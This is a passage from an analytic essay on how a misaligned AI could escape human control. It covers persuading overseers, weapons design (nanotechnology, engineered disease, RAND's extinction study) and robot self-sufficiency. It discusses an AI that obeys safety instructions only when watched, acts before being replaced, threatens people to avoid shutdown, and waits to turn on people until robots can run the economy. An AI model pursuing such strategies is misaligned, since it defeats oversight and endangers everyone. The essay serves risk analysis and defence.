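General warnings seem to do little. In *Just the Facts*, telling participants that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably make it less persuasive. More specific warnings seem to work better. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that pointed out manipulative tactics during the conversation. Participants who saw these notices moved 3.3 points towards the belief the AI was promoting, compared with 15.3 points for those who did not. However, the interface has to detect a tactic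 before it can point it out, which would be harder if an AI misled people by selecting true facts.

Developers can also restrict what their models will argue. Costello and colleagues found that telling a model to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them. These measures should help against people who misuse AI. They are less reliable against a misaligned model, which might follow such instructions only when it expected someone to check. AI companies also disagree about whether to track persuasion as a dangerous capability, so some may not know how much protection they need.

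The surest defences probably do not depend on the AI's cooperation. An organisation can require two people to approve any change to an AI's permissions or monitoring. If the AI has a 2 per cent chance of persuading each of them, and they decide independently, it has a 0.04 per cent chance of persuading both. Even if it could try 25 pairs, its chance of success would be about 1 per cent. But two colleagues who read the same AI-written summary are not independent, because an argument that convinces one will often convince the other. At least one of them needs information that the AI did not supply, and enough time to check it. An organisation could also bar some of the people who can shut the AI down from talking to it, though they would then know less about the system they were supposed to judge.

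## Weapons design

Technology has sometimes let a small group overpower a much larger one. The argument for ranking weapons design first is that an AI with enough scientific skill could gain a bigger technological lead than any human group ever has. If it invented a weapon nobody could counter, it might no longer need human approval, and a rule that two people must approve any change to the AI system would then stop protecting people.

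An AI in a data centre could design a weapon itself and pay others to do the physical work, as a small biotechnology company does for its products. Scientists already outsource much of their work. Companies make molecules to a customer's design, and contract laboratories run experiments for a fee.

Some researchers imagine a new technology, usually molecular nanotechnology (machinery built with atomic precision). Others think an engineered disease would be enough. Nanotechnology would give an AI far more power, but an engineered disease is much closer to what is possible now.

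### Yudkowsky's nanotechnology scenario

The best-known version is in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons why he expects advanced AI to kill everyone. In his scenario, an AI with internet access orders custom-made proteins from a commercial laboratory. It then bribes or persuades someone who doesn't know they are dealing with an AI to combine them. The proteins form a microscopic factory, which builds tougher machines that copy themselves using sunlight and air. These machines spread around the world unnoticed and kill everyone at the same moment.

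Yudkowsky calls this a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, because he thinks physics clearly permits such machines. He thinks a superintelligence would probably find something better.

An AI that attacked with ordinary robots would have to build them in factories that people could see and bomb, and an AI that killed its human workers would soon lose its electricity. Yudkowsky's machines would avoid the first problem by working in secret and the second by building whatever the AI needs after the attack. This is probably why nanotechnology matters so much to his argument, and it is why a less capable weapon cannot simply replace it.

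The AI would still need some skill at hacking, persuasion and concealment, but less than if it relied on those skills alone, because one unwitting helper would be enough. It might not even need an unwitting helper. In one of Yudkowsky's examples of a first critical try, the developers have explicitly authorised the AI to build nanotechnology.

In 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a longer scenario in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to The Spectator's review, *The end is nigh*, a fictional company called Galvanic develops an AI called Sable, which wipes out humanity with a laboratory-made disease that resembles cancer. The pandemic comes in several waves, according to *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, AI in Context's comparison of the book with its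 own video retelling. An attack in waves, rather than all at once, could give an AI time to replace the workers it was losing.

### Biology as proof that it is possible

In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares defend the physics of nanotechnology by pointing out that nature is already full of tiny machines. Algae are solar-powered factories a few thousandths of a millimetre wide that can double their numbers in less than a day. Every living cell contains ribosomes, which assemble proteins from genetic instructions and can make an enormous variety of structures.

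They also argue that an engineer could do much better than evolution, which works slowly and cannot plan. A mutation that improves reproductive success by 3 per cent, a large gain for a mutation, takes an average of 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000. Evolution also rarely produces improvements that require several changes at once, whereas an engineer can make them all together. If a useful design needs five genes, each carried by 10 per cent of the population, only one individual in 100,000 will have all five, so natural selection can hardly favour the combination.

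Evolution also builds mostly with weak materials. The forces that hold a folded protein in shape are at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond. Stronger materials would have been harder to improve by random changes, but a designer who chose each change would not have this problem.

All this makes it plausible that machines far better than living cells could exist. It is little help in estimating how long they would take to develop, which we need to know to judge which capability would come first. People knew from watching birds that heavy objects could fly, but they still needed centuries to build an aeroplane.

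### How much testing an inventor needs

Yudkowsky and Soares believe that a superintelligence could think at least 10,000 times faster than a person, and that the need for physical experiments would not slow it down much. But suppose an invention takes people five years of thinking and another five years of waiting for experiments. Thinking 10,000 times faster would shorten the project from ten years to five years and a few hours. To finish in six months, the AI would also have to eliminate nine-tenths of the waiting.

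An AI might speed up weapons design by running many experiments at once, choosing them better, or replacing them with simulations. The disagreement over whether it could resembles the one over computing power in AI research, where better judgement might also make up for a shortage of experiments. But laboratory work has delays that computing does not, because people have to order parts, prepare samples, maintain equipment and find out what went wrong.

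Sceptics can cite a good example from the history of nanotechnology. In the early 2000s, the Nanofactory Collaboration set out to build structures from diamond-like materials, a few atoms at a time, and hoped to have commercial factories by 2030. Almost everyone involved worked on theory. They designed and simulated tools for placing pairs of carbon atoms on a diamond surface, and found that the tools might stick to each other. The only experimental team gave up on diamond after ten months. The surface was extremely hard to image, so nobody could have told whether an atom had landed in the right place, and years of calculation about the best tool had not revealed this problem.

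A more intelligent designer would presumably have made fewer mistakes but would still have needed measurements, because the equations that govern atoms are too hard to solve exactly for anything complicated. Even with approximations, one high-quality simulation can occupy a supercomputer for days or weeks.

Yudkowsky answers arguments of this kind with the example of protein folding. Critics used to tell him that even a superintelligence might be unable to predict how proteins fold, and then Google DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to do it well. People should therefore be wary of declaring a scientific problem too hard for AI. But AlphaFold learned from structures that experimenters had spent decades working out, and nobody has comparable data on machines that do not exist yet.

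Yudkowsky points out that an AI could not learn to build nanotechnology by failing at it a million times, because the attempts would cost too much. He argues from this that an AI's good behaviour would have to carry over from safe training to very different and dangerous work. Its skill would have to carry over too. An AI can practise hacking much more cheaply, which is one reason to expect dangerous hacking ability earlier.

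Eric Drexler, who founded the study of molecular nanotechnology, takes a middle position. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, he says that the difficulty of designing proteins held the field back for 40 years and that AI has removed this obstacle. He expects AI to determine how fast the field advances from here. But he says the chain of developments still required "remains long" and runs through several generations of materials and devices. He considers nanotechnology less important than it might seem, because advances in robotics, production and automated research would have broadly similar effects.

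Defenders of Yudkowsky's argument often say that nanotechnology is only an illustration, and that an AI that couldn't use it would find another method. This is partly fair, since nobody can list every invention open to a superintelligence. But people presumably chose nanotechnology because it seemed the clearest example. If it turns out to need years of visible laboratory work, they should be at least slightly less confident that a superintelligence could easily produce an unbeatable invention.

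Even if the sceptics are wrong about the timing, nanotechnology is an odd candidate for the first decisive capability. An AI that could develop it in weeks with hardly any testing would have to be far ahead of human scientists. It would very likely be far ahead of human hackers too, and could have used its hacking skill earlier. The scenario makes most sense after an intelligence explosion, in which case the first decisive capability would have been skill at AI research.

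### What the evidence on biology shows

A pathogen copies itself without a factory, so an AI that used one as a weapon would have much less to invent. The pathogen also could not infect the computers the AI runs on.

Researchers have mostly studied whether AI could help people make biological weapons, and few have tested what an AI could do by itself. Those studies of human misuse still matter for loss of control because an AI without a body would have to work through people, at least until laboratories can run without them. A test of whether AI can guide a beginner through laboratory work is also a rough test of whether it could direct a hired helper.

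The results so far are mixed. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (2026) describes the nonprofit SecureBio's test of practical troubleshooting in virology, a skill that people usually gain through years of lab work. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of the expert virologists who took it. But when another nonprofit, Active Site, asked 153 beginners to attempt five tasks in a real laboratory, AI did not significantly help. Only 5 to 7 per cent completed the three core tasks, whether they had an AI model or just the internet, and participants often named YouTube as their most useful resource.

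Knowing what to do is evidently different from getting an inexperienced person to do it. The laboratory trial is better evidence about whether an AI could get a novice to do the work, but it used models from mid-2025. Developers have released much stronger ones since. An AI with money could hire an experienced technician instead. Google's and Anthropic's exercises with biologists suggest that this would help, since models generally sped up experts but confused novices by leaving out details or agreeing with them too readily.

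AI companies have become less willing to rule out serious danger. In December 2025, OpenAI said GPT-5.2 was close to being able to help novices cause severe biological harm. Two months later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 with the safeguards it reserves for models that might give real help with biological weapons. Anthropic did not think the model needed the next level of protection, but said it was unsure how its test results would translate to the real world. Models are also getting better at recognising tests, which makes reassuring results harder to trust.

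AI systems built specifically for biology have also advanced. In September 2025, scientists reported that they had used one to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria but not people, and that many of the viruses worked when made. Richard Moulange, who studies biological risk at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, called this a step change in an interview with 80,000 Hours. The experiment shows how good the designs have become, but it also supports the sceptics' point about testing, because the scientists had to build and test the viruses to learn which ones worked.

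According to Transformer, experts doubt that even the best virologists could use current models to create a new, highly lethal and very contagious pathogen. Harvard's Belfer Center finds that the need for laboratories, trained staff, equipment and experiments still hinders misuse, but that these barriers are weakening.

The United States alone awards nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and medicine every year, yet biological attacks are extremely rare, mainly because hardly anyone wants to carry one out. People's lack of motive isn't evidence about what a misaligned AI would do. The practical difficulties are more relevant. Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult determined to kill on a large scale, failed in its attempts at biological weapons. Its nerve agent attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 14 people, far fewer than it had hoped.

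### RAND's study of extinction

In 2025, the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published a study of whether AI could kill every human being, leaving aside whether it would want to. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025). His team hypothesised that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove this.

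They found no plausible way for an AI to kill everyone with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, people are too numerous and too spread out for the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter to kill them all. Such an attack would still be worse than any catastrophe in history.

Disease was harder to dismiss. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The team thought a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, but communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to find them. The team could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk but could not rule it out, according to the full report, quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

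The team thought the climate case might disprove their hypothesis. Ordinary global warming would not cause extinction because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and a few hundred million tonnes of them could make the planet uninhabitable. They accepted this as an extinction threat, though it was unclear what AI would contribute. Someone would have to run an enormous chemical industry and hide it from international monitors.

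Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed in any of these cases:

- the goal of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems involved, such as missile launchers or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- a way to keep running without people to maintain it

The first of these is a motive. The others correspond roughly to hacking, persuasion and self-sufficiency, which are rival candidates for the decisive capability. Weapons design matters in the disease case but is not on the general list. If RAND is right, an AI that was excellent at inventing weapons but poor at everything else would fail.

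The RAND study is seriously limited because it covers only methods people already know about. Yudkowsky's argument is that a superintelligence would find others. Its findings are therefore much stronger evidence about an AI with roughly human scientific ability than about one far beyond it.

### Killing people and controlling them

Extinction is also a different outcome from loss of control, and it can be much harder to bring about. Germany's bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940 killed about 1,150 people, roughly one in 8,000 of the Dutch population, and the Netherlands surrendered. An AI that had already gained power could kill the rest of humanity later, by any method and at any speed. Yudkowsky and Soares expect something like this. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, another supplement to their book, they say the most likely outcome is that an AI uses up the Earth's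 resources for its own purposes, and people die as a result.

But Germany also had an army in the Netherlands. After the bombing brought about the surrender, its soldiers could occupy the country, arrest people who resisted and keep the railways running. A weapon would let an AI force a surrender, but it would not give the AI an army to control the country afterwards.

RAND's three cases show how badly the weapons in them would serve an AI that wanted to stay in power.

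| Method | RAND's finding on extinction | Likely effect on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | No plausible way to kill everyone | It would destroy much of the AI's hardware and electricity supply |
| Engineered disease | Cannot be ruled out | It would spare the machines but kill the people who maintain them |
| Extreme heating of the climate | Possible in principle | The AI would need control of a large industry before it started |

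Disease looks like the best of the three options for an AI because it leaves power stations and data centres standing. But RAND expected the infrastructure that AI depends on to shut down once enough people had died. An AI could survive only if machines were already doing the work of running that infrastructure. In that case, automation would have made the takeover possible, and the weapon would remove the last opposition.

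A biological weapon could therefore give an AI a major strategic advantage but not a decisive one. Nanotechnology of the kind Yudkowsky describes would provide both, but an AI is much less likely to get it early.

An AI might do better by threatening to use a weapon than by using it. A threat would leave its human workers alive, and the AI could demand something simple, such as that nobody switch it off. For the threat to work, people would have to believe that the AI could carry it out and that it would hold back if they complied. An AI that still needed human engineers would also be threatening itself, as it would by threatening a power grid, so people might suspect a bluff. They would have more reason to believe an AI that expected them to shut it down anyway, or that did not care whether it survived.

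The experience of nuclear powers suggests that threats work better for preventing an attack than for making people obey. Nuclear weapons have probably protected the countries that own them, but they did not give the United States control of Vietnam or the Soviet Union control of Afghanistan. An AI would be in a weaker position than either country, because people could look for its hardware, develop vaccines and prepare to disconnect it while they pretended to cooperate.

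A threat that worked for only a year or two could still be enough if the AI used the time to build robots or improve itself. The weapon would then be a necessary step, and perhaps the first that people could not undo. This is probably the best case for calling weapons design decisive without relying on nanotechnology. But it requires people to leave a hostile AI running for a long time despite having strong reasons to stop it.

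Not every AI would need to plan that far ahead. As Sotala points out, one that turned against its developers might only want more freedom to act, or protection from a more powerful AI. He also describes how a catastrophe could lead indirectly to loss of control. If an attack killed tens of millions of people, governments would find it harder to cooperate and plan, and another AI project might then go wrong with nobody able to contain it. The weapon would then have made loss of control possible, even though the AI that used it never gained power.

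### Stopping a design from becoming a weapon

A design is harmless until someone makes it, so people can intervene at the laboratory or the supplier as well as at the AI company. Companies that make DNA can check whether an order contains dangerous sequences and whether the customer has a good reason to want them. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6, it also tested whether models could get around such checks, and none could reliably design DNA that both passed screening and worked.

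The checks help only if companies carry them out. Transformer reported that, as of February 2026, no US law required them to, although two senators had just introduced a bill that would. The Belfer Center thinks that current rules for advanced AI depend too much on companies' voluntary restraint.

Other measures would help no matter who the attacker was. RAND recommends better pandemic surveillance, fewer nuclear weapons and restrictions on the most potent greenhouse gases. David Manheim, a researcher on catastrophic risks, told Transformer that most of what should be done about biological risk has nothing to do with AI. He would also leave the microbiology of infectious diseases out of AI training data, which would make models less useful for some medical research but much harder to misuse.

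Better vaccines and faster detection would make an AI's threats less frightening. They would do little against the machines Yudkowsky describes, which would kill everyone before anyone knew they existed. But an AI would have to start building those machines by placing an order with a laboratory, and would probably fail many times. A supplier that checked who its customers were would have some chance of noticing. It would have much less chance if the AI were working for a pharmaceutical company, with a research budget and a legitimate reason to order almost anything.

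## Robotics and economic self-sufficiency

An AI that used a weapon to kill everyone would also kill the people who keep its chips running. If it wanted to survive, it could not safely do without people until machines could run the power stations, mines and chip factories. On this argument, human extinction, the most extreme form of loss of control, could happen only after robots were able to run an economy.

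Such an economy would also give an AI physical force. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) argues that a state with automated industry could outproduce any rival in every kind of weapon and would need ever fewer soldiers to use them. The same would be true of an AI that controlled the industry, and it would no longer have to trick or frighten anyone into helping it.

An AI with its own factories and army would very probably be beyond anyone's control, but it is much less clear that loss of control would require them.

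### What self-sufficient AI would have to do

In January 2026, Cotra proposed on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that self-sufficient AI be defined as a set of AI systems and supporting machinery that could keep making more copies of the AI indefinitely if every human suddenly died. She hoped this would be easier to argue about than "artificial general intelligence", a term so vague that some people already applied it to existing models.

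The work would get harder as the AI population grew:

1. Robots would have to maintain, repair and eventually replace the power stations, chips and buildings that the AI already used.
2. To make more copies, the AI could at first improve its own software, so that more of them fitted on the same chips.
3. Once those savings ran out, robots would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power stations.
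4. As materials and fuels became scarce, the AI would need to find substitutes. It would also have to cope with heat and pollution from its own industry, and prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

The later steps would require science that doesn't exist yet. Cotra thinks the AI might eventually run on microscopic machines, a little like bacteria, that copy themselves within hours.

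Cotra's definition depends on what people have built as well as how capable the AI is. Suppose an AI could run a power station by operating robots, but people were still doing the job. If everyone died, the AI might not be able to build enough robots before the electricity failed. Cotra expects this gap between ability and use to be short. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption in the AI industry by more than a couple of years, because AI companies already automate as much of their work as they can.

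An AI might not need the whole supply chain at first. Solar panels can work for decades, and a world without people would be full of abandoned chips. A small number of robots could perhaps run on these while the AI rebuilt the rest, using chipmaking methods too slow for any business to use today. If so, self-sufficiency might take far fewer robots than Cotra's description suggests. But the AI would need a power supply that did not rely on the grid, and it could not rehearse the plan.

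Cotra, however, finds it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep robust control of it while still depending on people for key physical tasks. They could also manipulate or coerce people into building the machinery that would make them self-sufficient. Dependence would stop an AI from killing everyone, but not necessarily from ruling them, since human rulers have always depended on the people they ruled. Cotra therefore warns against waiting for self-sufficient AI before putting safeguards in place.

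### Ten years or fifty

In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate published in the magazine *Asterisk* in 2026, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about when AI might become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks it might happen within five years and is more likely than not within ten. Lee, a journalist who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots, thinks this is far too early. He gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20 per cent.

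Lee's main reason is that physical technology has repeatedly taken longer than people expected. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where small wheeled robots from the company Starship were delivering lunches. They worked well and seemed to need no further breakthrough, so he wrote that they might soon be everywhere. Starship has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still not everywhere. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has working technology but will still need years to build enough cars and get permission to operate them.

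Robot forecasts have a poor record. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) quotes a Wall Street analyst who said in 1983 that the real market for personal robots was ten years away. In 2005, a South Korean minister predicted that every household in the country would have a robot by 2020. Bhamidipaty and colleagues nevertheless think the robots are now coming, partly because general-purpose AI models have proved surprisingly good at controlling them.

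This record is a good reason to distrust forecasts that robotics will speed up if they give no specific cause. It counts for less against Cotra's forecast, because she expects the speedup to come from AI systems that are much more intelligent than today's and learn new tasks from little experience. Someone who doubts that automated AI research will produce such systems should probably move somewhat towards Lee's dates.

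### Hands and brains

Lee and Cotra disagree about why humanoid robots are not yet very useful. Lee blames their hardware, especially their hands. A human hand is full of touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has argued that engineers lack the sensors to record how people do this, so robots have little data to learn from. Cotra thinks the bigger problem is the AI controlling the robots, and she believes the same was true of self-driving cars.

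Tests from the second half of 2026 give each of them some support. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which general-purpose language models controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model had five practice attempts at each of ten tasks and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes, with different rooms, lighting and layouts. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 43.

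Google tested its Gemini Robotics 2.5 model on humanoid robots on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports that the robots sorted loose metal brackets into containers with 96 per cent success. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that Google's July results were much more mixed for an earlier model using five-fingered hands.

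| Task | Where | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting a part onto a cart | Simulation, GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% |
| Sorting metal brackets | Car factories | 96% |
| Unscrewing a light bulb | Real robot, five-fingered hands | 92% |
| Tying a rubbish bag | Real robot, five-fingered hands | 44% |
| Screwing in a light bulb | Real robot, five-fingered hands | 36% |
| Using a dustpan | Real robot, five-fingered hands | 32% |
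| Putting a dish in a dishwasher | Simulation, all models | 6% |
| Loading a washing machine | Simulation, all models | 0% |

The tests used different robots and rules, so small differences between the figures mean little. The large differences fit Lee's view that handling awkward or soft objects is the hard part. Even 96 per cent may be less impressive than it sounds. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that Google did not disclose the number of trials, how long they lasted or how fast the line moved. If the figure applies to each bracket separately, a robot would get every bracket right in only 44 per cent of batches of twenty, and someone would have to correct the other batches.

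But in the simulation, models with identical bodies got very different results, which suggests that better control alone still brings large gains. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) found something similar with a real G1 robot. The researchers gave Astra a memory of the room and a set of ready-made movements, and the robot tidied a kitchen it had never seen, with no extra training.

Binder makes what may be the best argument that a robot's hands matter less than its intelligence. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and amputees have farmed and welded with a split hook, which has two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. A crude hand can evidently do a lot of skilled work if a good enough mind controls it. Lee partly concedes the point, saying that if cheap, reliable robots had poor hands, people could redesign machines with bigger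 knobs.

AI models cannot yet control robots reliably enough for this. Bhamidipaty and colleagues put five Claude models in charge of a simulated robot in everyday situations designed to provoke mistakes. The models often misunderstood their surroundings, and one brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. They nearly always behaved well when they only had to describe in writing what they would do. Models that make such mistakes when controlling a robot could not look after a power station without human help.

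### Robots that break down

Lee thinks durability is at least as big an obstacle as dexterity. He says a prototype costs perhaps a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on its battery and needs repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. A robot whose elbow motor wears out every week is not worth buying, however clever it is.

The number of robots at work depends heavily on how long each one lasts. If factories made ten million robots a year and each lasted ten years, 100 million would eventually be at work. If each lasted a week and nothing could repair it, there would never be more than about 190,000. If robots could repair one another, more would stay in service, but some would spend their time on repairs instead of running mines.

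Lee also expects specialised machines to remain cheaper than humanoids for most jobs. A company might bolt a robot arm to the factory floor and pay a person to set a box of parts beside it. Machines would do 95 to 99 per cent of the work, and there would be little reason to automate the rest. An AI trying to operate without people would then have a serious problem, because even the last 1 per cent could include jobs it needs done to survive. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over many of these odd jobs together, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time.

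Living tissue heals, and Lee thinks robots may need a completely different technology to match it, which could take decades to develop. Cotra thinks a superintelligent AI might develop such a technology first and skip most of the robots. It could direct laboratory work that led to partly biological machines like those in Yudkowsky's scenario, in which case the capability that made loss of control possible would be scientific research.

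### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings keep a particular machine from going wrong, and much of this knowledge may not be written down.

Cotra replies that chip companies would profit from automating these workers' jobs, so developers would probably have trained AI systems on the same tasks while the workers were still there. Cotra adds that a sufficiently general AI could do an unfamiliar job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee doubts that automation would be so profitable, since removing the workers would not make a factory run much faster. Cotra answers that AI companies want far more chips than existing factories can make, and that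 a shortage of skilled staff is one of the things holding back new factories.

Her first reply is persuasive for chip factories, where each hour of production is worth a lot. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, pointed out that chipmaking also relies on many suppliers with less reason to automate. An AI could learn these trades before acting by working alongside the people who knew them, unless it had to act early, perhaps because its developers were about to replace it.

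### How fast robot production could grow

Even a perfect robot would take time to build in large numbers. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. Denain and Rivière do not trust this trend, because production started from a very small base and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing.

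Factories can expand production much faster in an emergency. When the Second World War transformed demand, the growth of American fighter plane production rose from a factor of 1.25 a year to a factor of 2.8. A new robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China if spending is unlimited, and two years or more in most Western countries, although converting a car factory could be quicker.

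The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor lift a heavy limb. If robot makers bought the whole world's supply, they could build about 500,000 humanoids a year, roughly 30 times as many as in 2025. More dexterous hands would worsen the shortage. Tesla's current design has about 50 actuators (the motorised parts that move joints) in each hand. If much of the industry followed it, each robot might need at least three times as many reducers.

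Denain and Rivière think that if demand surges at the end of 2027 because robots become able to do most manual work, production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million is plausible. They assume ordinary people manage the expansion and mostly leave out the effect of robots building more robots.

Binder uses the US government's input–output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, to calculate how fast an economy could grow if it could manufacture its own workers. At present, a country that doubled its factories would not have the staff to run them, so countries consume about four-fifths of what they make. An automated economy could reinvest nearly everything. In a simplified example, if a million dollars' worth of machinery could produce $700,000 worth of new machinery a year after allowing for wear, and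 all of it went straight back into production, the stock would double in about a year. Binder's detailed calculation, which assumes no new technology, also gives a doubling time of roughly a year, or well under two years allowing for construction delays.

The transition would be slower. Today's economy has few autonomous robots and too few of the machine tools needed to build them, so Binder expects total production to take several years to double. Electricity generation would take about four years to double, then another two to double again. A note posted with a podcast interview of Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), objects that his analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. This seems right, since all his conclusions depend on the assumption that AI can do the work.

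Binder also considers that some tasks might resist automation. He argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, because everyone freed from the other tasks could do the remaining ones. This addresses doubts that growth would be fast, but not Lee's argument, because an economy could grow twentyfold and still stop if the people doing the remaining tasks died or went on strike.

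### Kokotajlo's robot economy

Kokotajlo expects much faster growth because he assumes superintelligent AI would direct it. In *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027* (Rodriguez, 2025), he says that after automating research, AI systems would be limited mainly by how little they could do in the physical world. Companies would buy or partner with car factories, which use similar parts and materials, and convert them to make robots. Governments would see a rival country's superintelligence as a threat to their existence and support a build-up like the mobilisations of the Second World War.

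At first, people would do most of the work. Companies would pay millions of them to build factories in special economic zones, where a government relaxes its usual rules. An AI watching through each worker's phone would explain where to put each part, so the workers would not need to understand construction. Kokotajlo calls these workers "moist robots". He thinks this stage could go about five times as fast as American wartime mobilisation, and that growth would speed up again once real robots did most of the work.

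He suggests, as an upper limit, that an automated economy might double in size every few weeks or even every few hours. Physics allows this, since grass doubles every few weeks and algae in a few hours. But grass grows from sunlight, water and air, while a robot needs gears, chips and motors from many different factories. The comparison reasonably answers the objection that such growth is impossible in principle, but it is a poor guide to the first few years, which matter most to the question of which capability comes first.

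Lee allows ten to twenty years to get from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion robots. Most of his fifty years must therefore be for developing the prototype. Kokotajlo thinks a superintelligence could shorten that stage drastically. The wartime comparisons cannot settle this part of the disagreement because they start from a working design.

In Kokotajlo's account, people build the robot economy for the AI because investors want the profits and governments want the military advantage, so the AI does not have to seize anything. A misaligned AI could wait until the economy could run without people, much as Agent-5 does in *AI 2027*. Progress in robotics then determines when it becomes safe for the AI to turn on people, but the AI may have become impossible to remove before then.

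### How many people an AI would still need

Cotra thinks a weaker milestone than full self-sufficiency may matter more to governments. She asked Lee to imagine unskilled workers wearing head cameras and earpieces and following an AI's instructions. The AI would supply all the expertise, leaving the workers only the manual labor.

Lee agreed that this could be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything, but he doubted that people would tolerate it. Kokotajlo's version is more believable on this point because his workers are paid and have no obvious reason to object. They could still stop working if they learned that the AI had turned against everyone else.

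They also disagreed about how many people AI systems would still need. Cotra guesses that today's systems depend on tens of millions of people, and thinks this number might fall to thousands as millions of robots take over nearly all the physical work. Lee thinks it would stay far higher, because the remaining jobs are scattered around the world. If a material comes from one mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine when a robot gets stuck. Others would have to climb telephone poles and crawl under buildings to repair cables.

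The number of human workers an AI still needed would affect how much skill it needed in other areas. To keep tens of millions of people at work, it would need the support of something like a national government, and trade with the countries that supplied its materials. If it needed only a few thousand, it might manage with one company's staff, or with people it had bribed or threatened. Cotra thinks that once the number is in the thousands or hundreds, "a small number of coerced people or willing defectors" becomes a serious concern. Progress in robotics could therefore make a takeover possible well before robots replaced the last worker, because an AI with fairly ordinary powers of persuasion could get the human help it still needed.

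Robotics is a strong candidate for the decisive capability in human extinction, because an AI that wanted to survive that extinction would have to wait for robotics even if it had every other ability. For an AI that only wanted to rule, the decisive capability would more likely be whatever let it control enough workers, and robots would reduce the number it needed.

### AI systems earning money

An AI that could earn enough money could pay its workers instead of threatening them. But models that outperform experts at many short tasks apparently still struggle to keep a simple business going. In January 2026, Cotra gave running a profitable vending machine as an example of useful work that Claude Opus 4.5 could not do. She thought AI agents did badly at long, open-ended projects because they were worse than people at learning on the job and remembering what mattered. In August, Binder compared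 watching Claude run a small shop to watching a child run a lemonade stand.

Even a profitable vending machine would not earn enough to run an independent AI. A copy of the five-terabyte model described earlier would need at least 64 chips. If each chip cost $2 an hour to rent, the copy would have to earn about $1.1 million a year to keep running. A model that sold programming or other remote work might earn that much, because it could do many jobs at once. The vending machine is better evidence about whether an AI could manage a company for years without help.

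An AI might not need to earn money itself, though. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks if it replaced labour costing $30 an hour. With returns near that rate, investors would pay for the robots, and an AI that gave a company good advice could influence how the company used them. The money would legally belong to the company, but this would be an obstacle only while the company's managers could overrule the AI.

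### Keeping people necessary

Large-scale robot production is much easier to notice than most of the other dangers. Denain and Rivière estimate that making ten million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas and at least 40,000 people to staff them. These factories would be very hard to hide, even if an AI hid its intentions while people built them.

Cotra wants researchers to map everything that AI production relies on and to track how many people could be removed without stopping it. No such map exists. She expects a confusing period in which machines do most of the work and nobody knows whether the few remaining people are essential. Both she and Lee would watch how many humanoid robots companies make. Lee would look especially at how much the robots cost and how easy they are to repair. Cotra would look especially at whether their hands improve and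 how much of the work in chip factories machines have taken over.

Stopping the process would be hard. Binder points out that companies could build an automated economy almost anywhere, so a country that refused to allow one would fall behind countries that did. If production doubled every year, a two-year lead would mean four times the output.

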